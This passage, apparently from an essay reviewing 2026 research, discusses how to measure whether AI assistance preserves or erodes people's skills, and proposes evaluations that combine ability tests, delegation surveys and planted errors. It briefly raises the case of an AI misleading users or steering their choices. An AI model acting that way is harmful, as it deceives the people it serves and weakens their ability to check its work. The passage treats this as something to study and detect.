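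Fan proposes linking consenting users' AI usage records to independent tests of their abilities. Researchers would also vary whether the AI gives people answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work. This could reveal which kinds of help preserve skill, whereas comparing people who use AI with people who don't wouldn't separate them. The difference between the ordinary chatbot and the tutoring version in Bastani's experiment suggests this is worth finding out. Fan says current data can't show whether AI is already making whole populations less skilled, and doesn't claim that it is.

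This proposal would fill a gap in the fourth requirement. If people who are training now never learn to do a task without AI, they won't be able to check an AI's work on it later, and measuring the skills of today's experts won't reveal the problem. But Fan's tests wouldn't show whether the AI had misled people or steered their choices.

Other work from 2026 covers different parts of the definition. The paper on the epistemology of complementarity covers the accuracy of decisions made by a person and an AI together, but not what happens to the person. *Who's in Charge?* examines people's beliefs and choices, but it can't test their skills or follow them after a conversation ends. An evaluator could combine these approaches by testing people alone and with the AI, asking them later about the choices they delegated, and repeating both tests after several months. Adding a few known errors to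 the AI's answers would also show whether people could still catch them.
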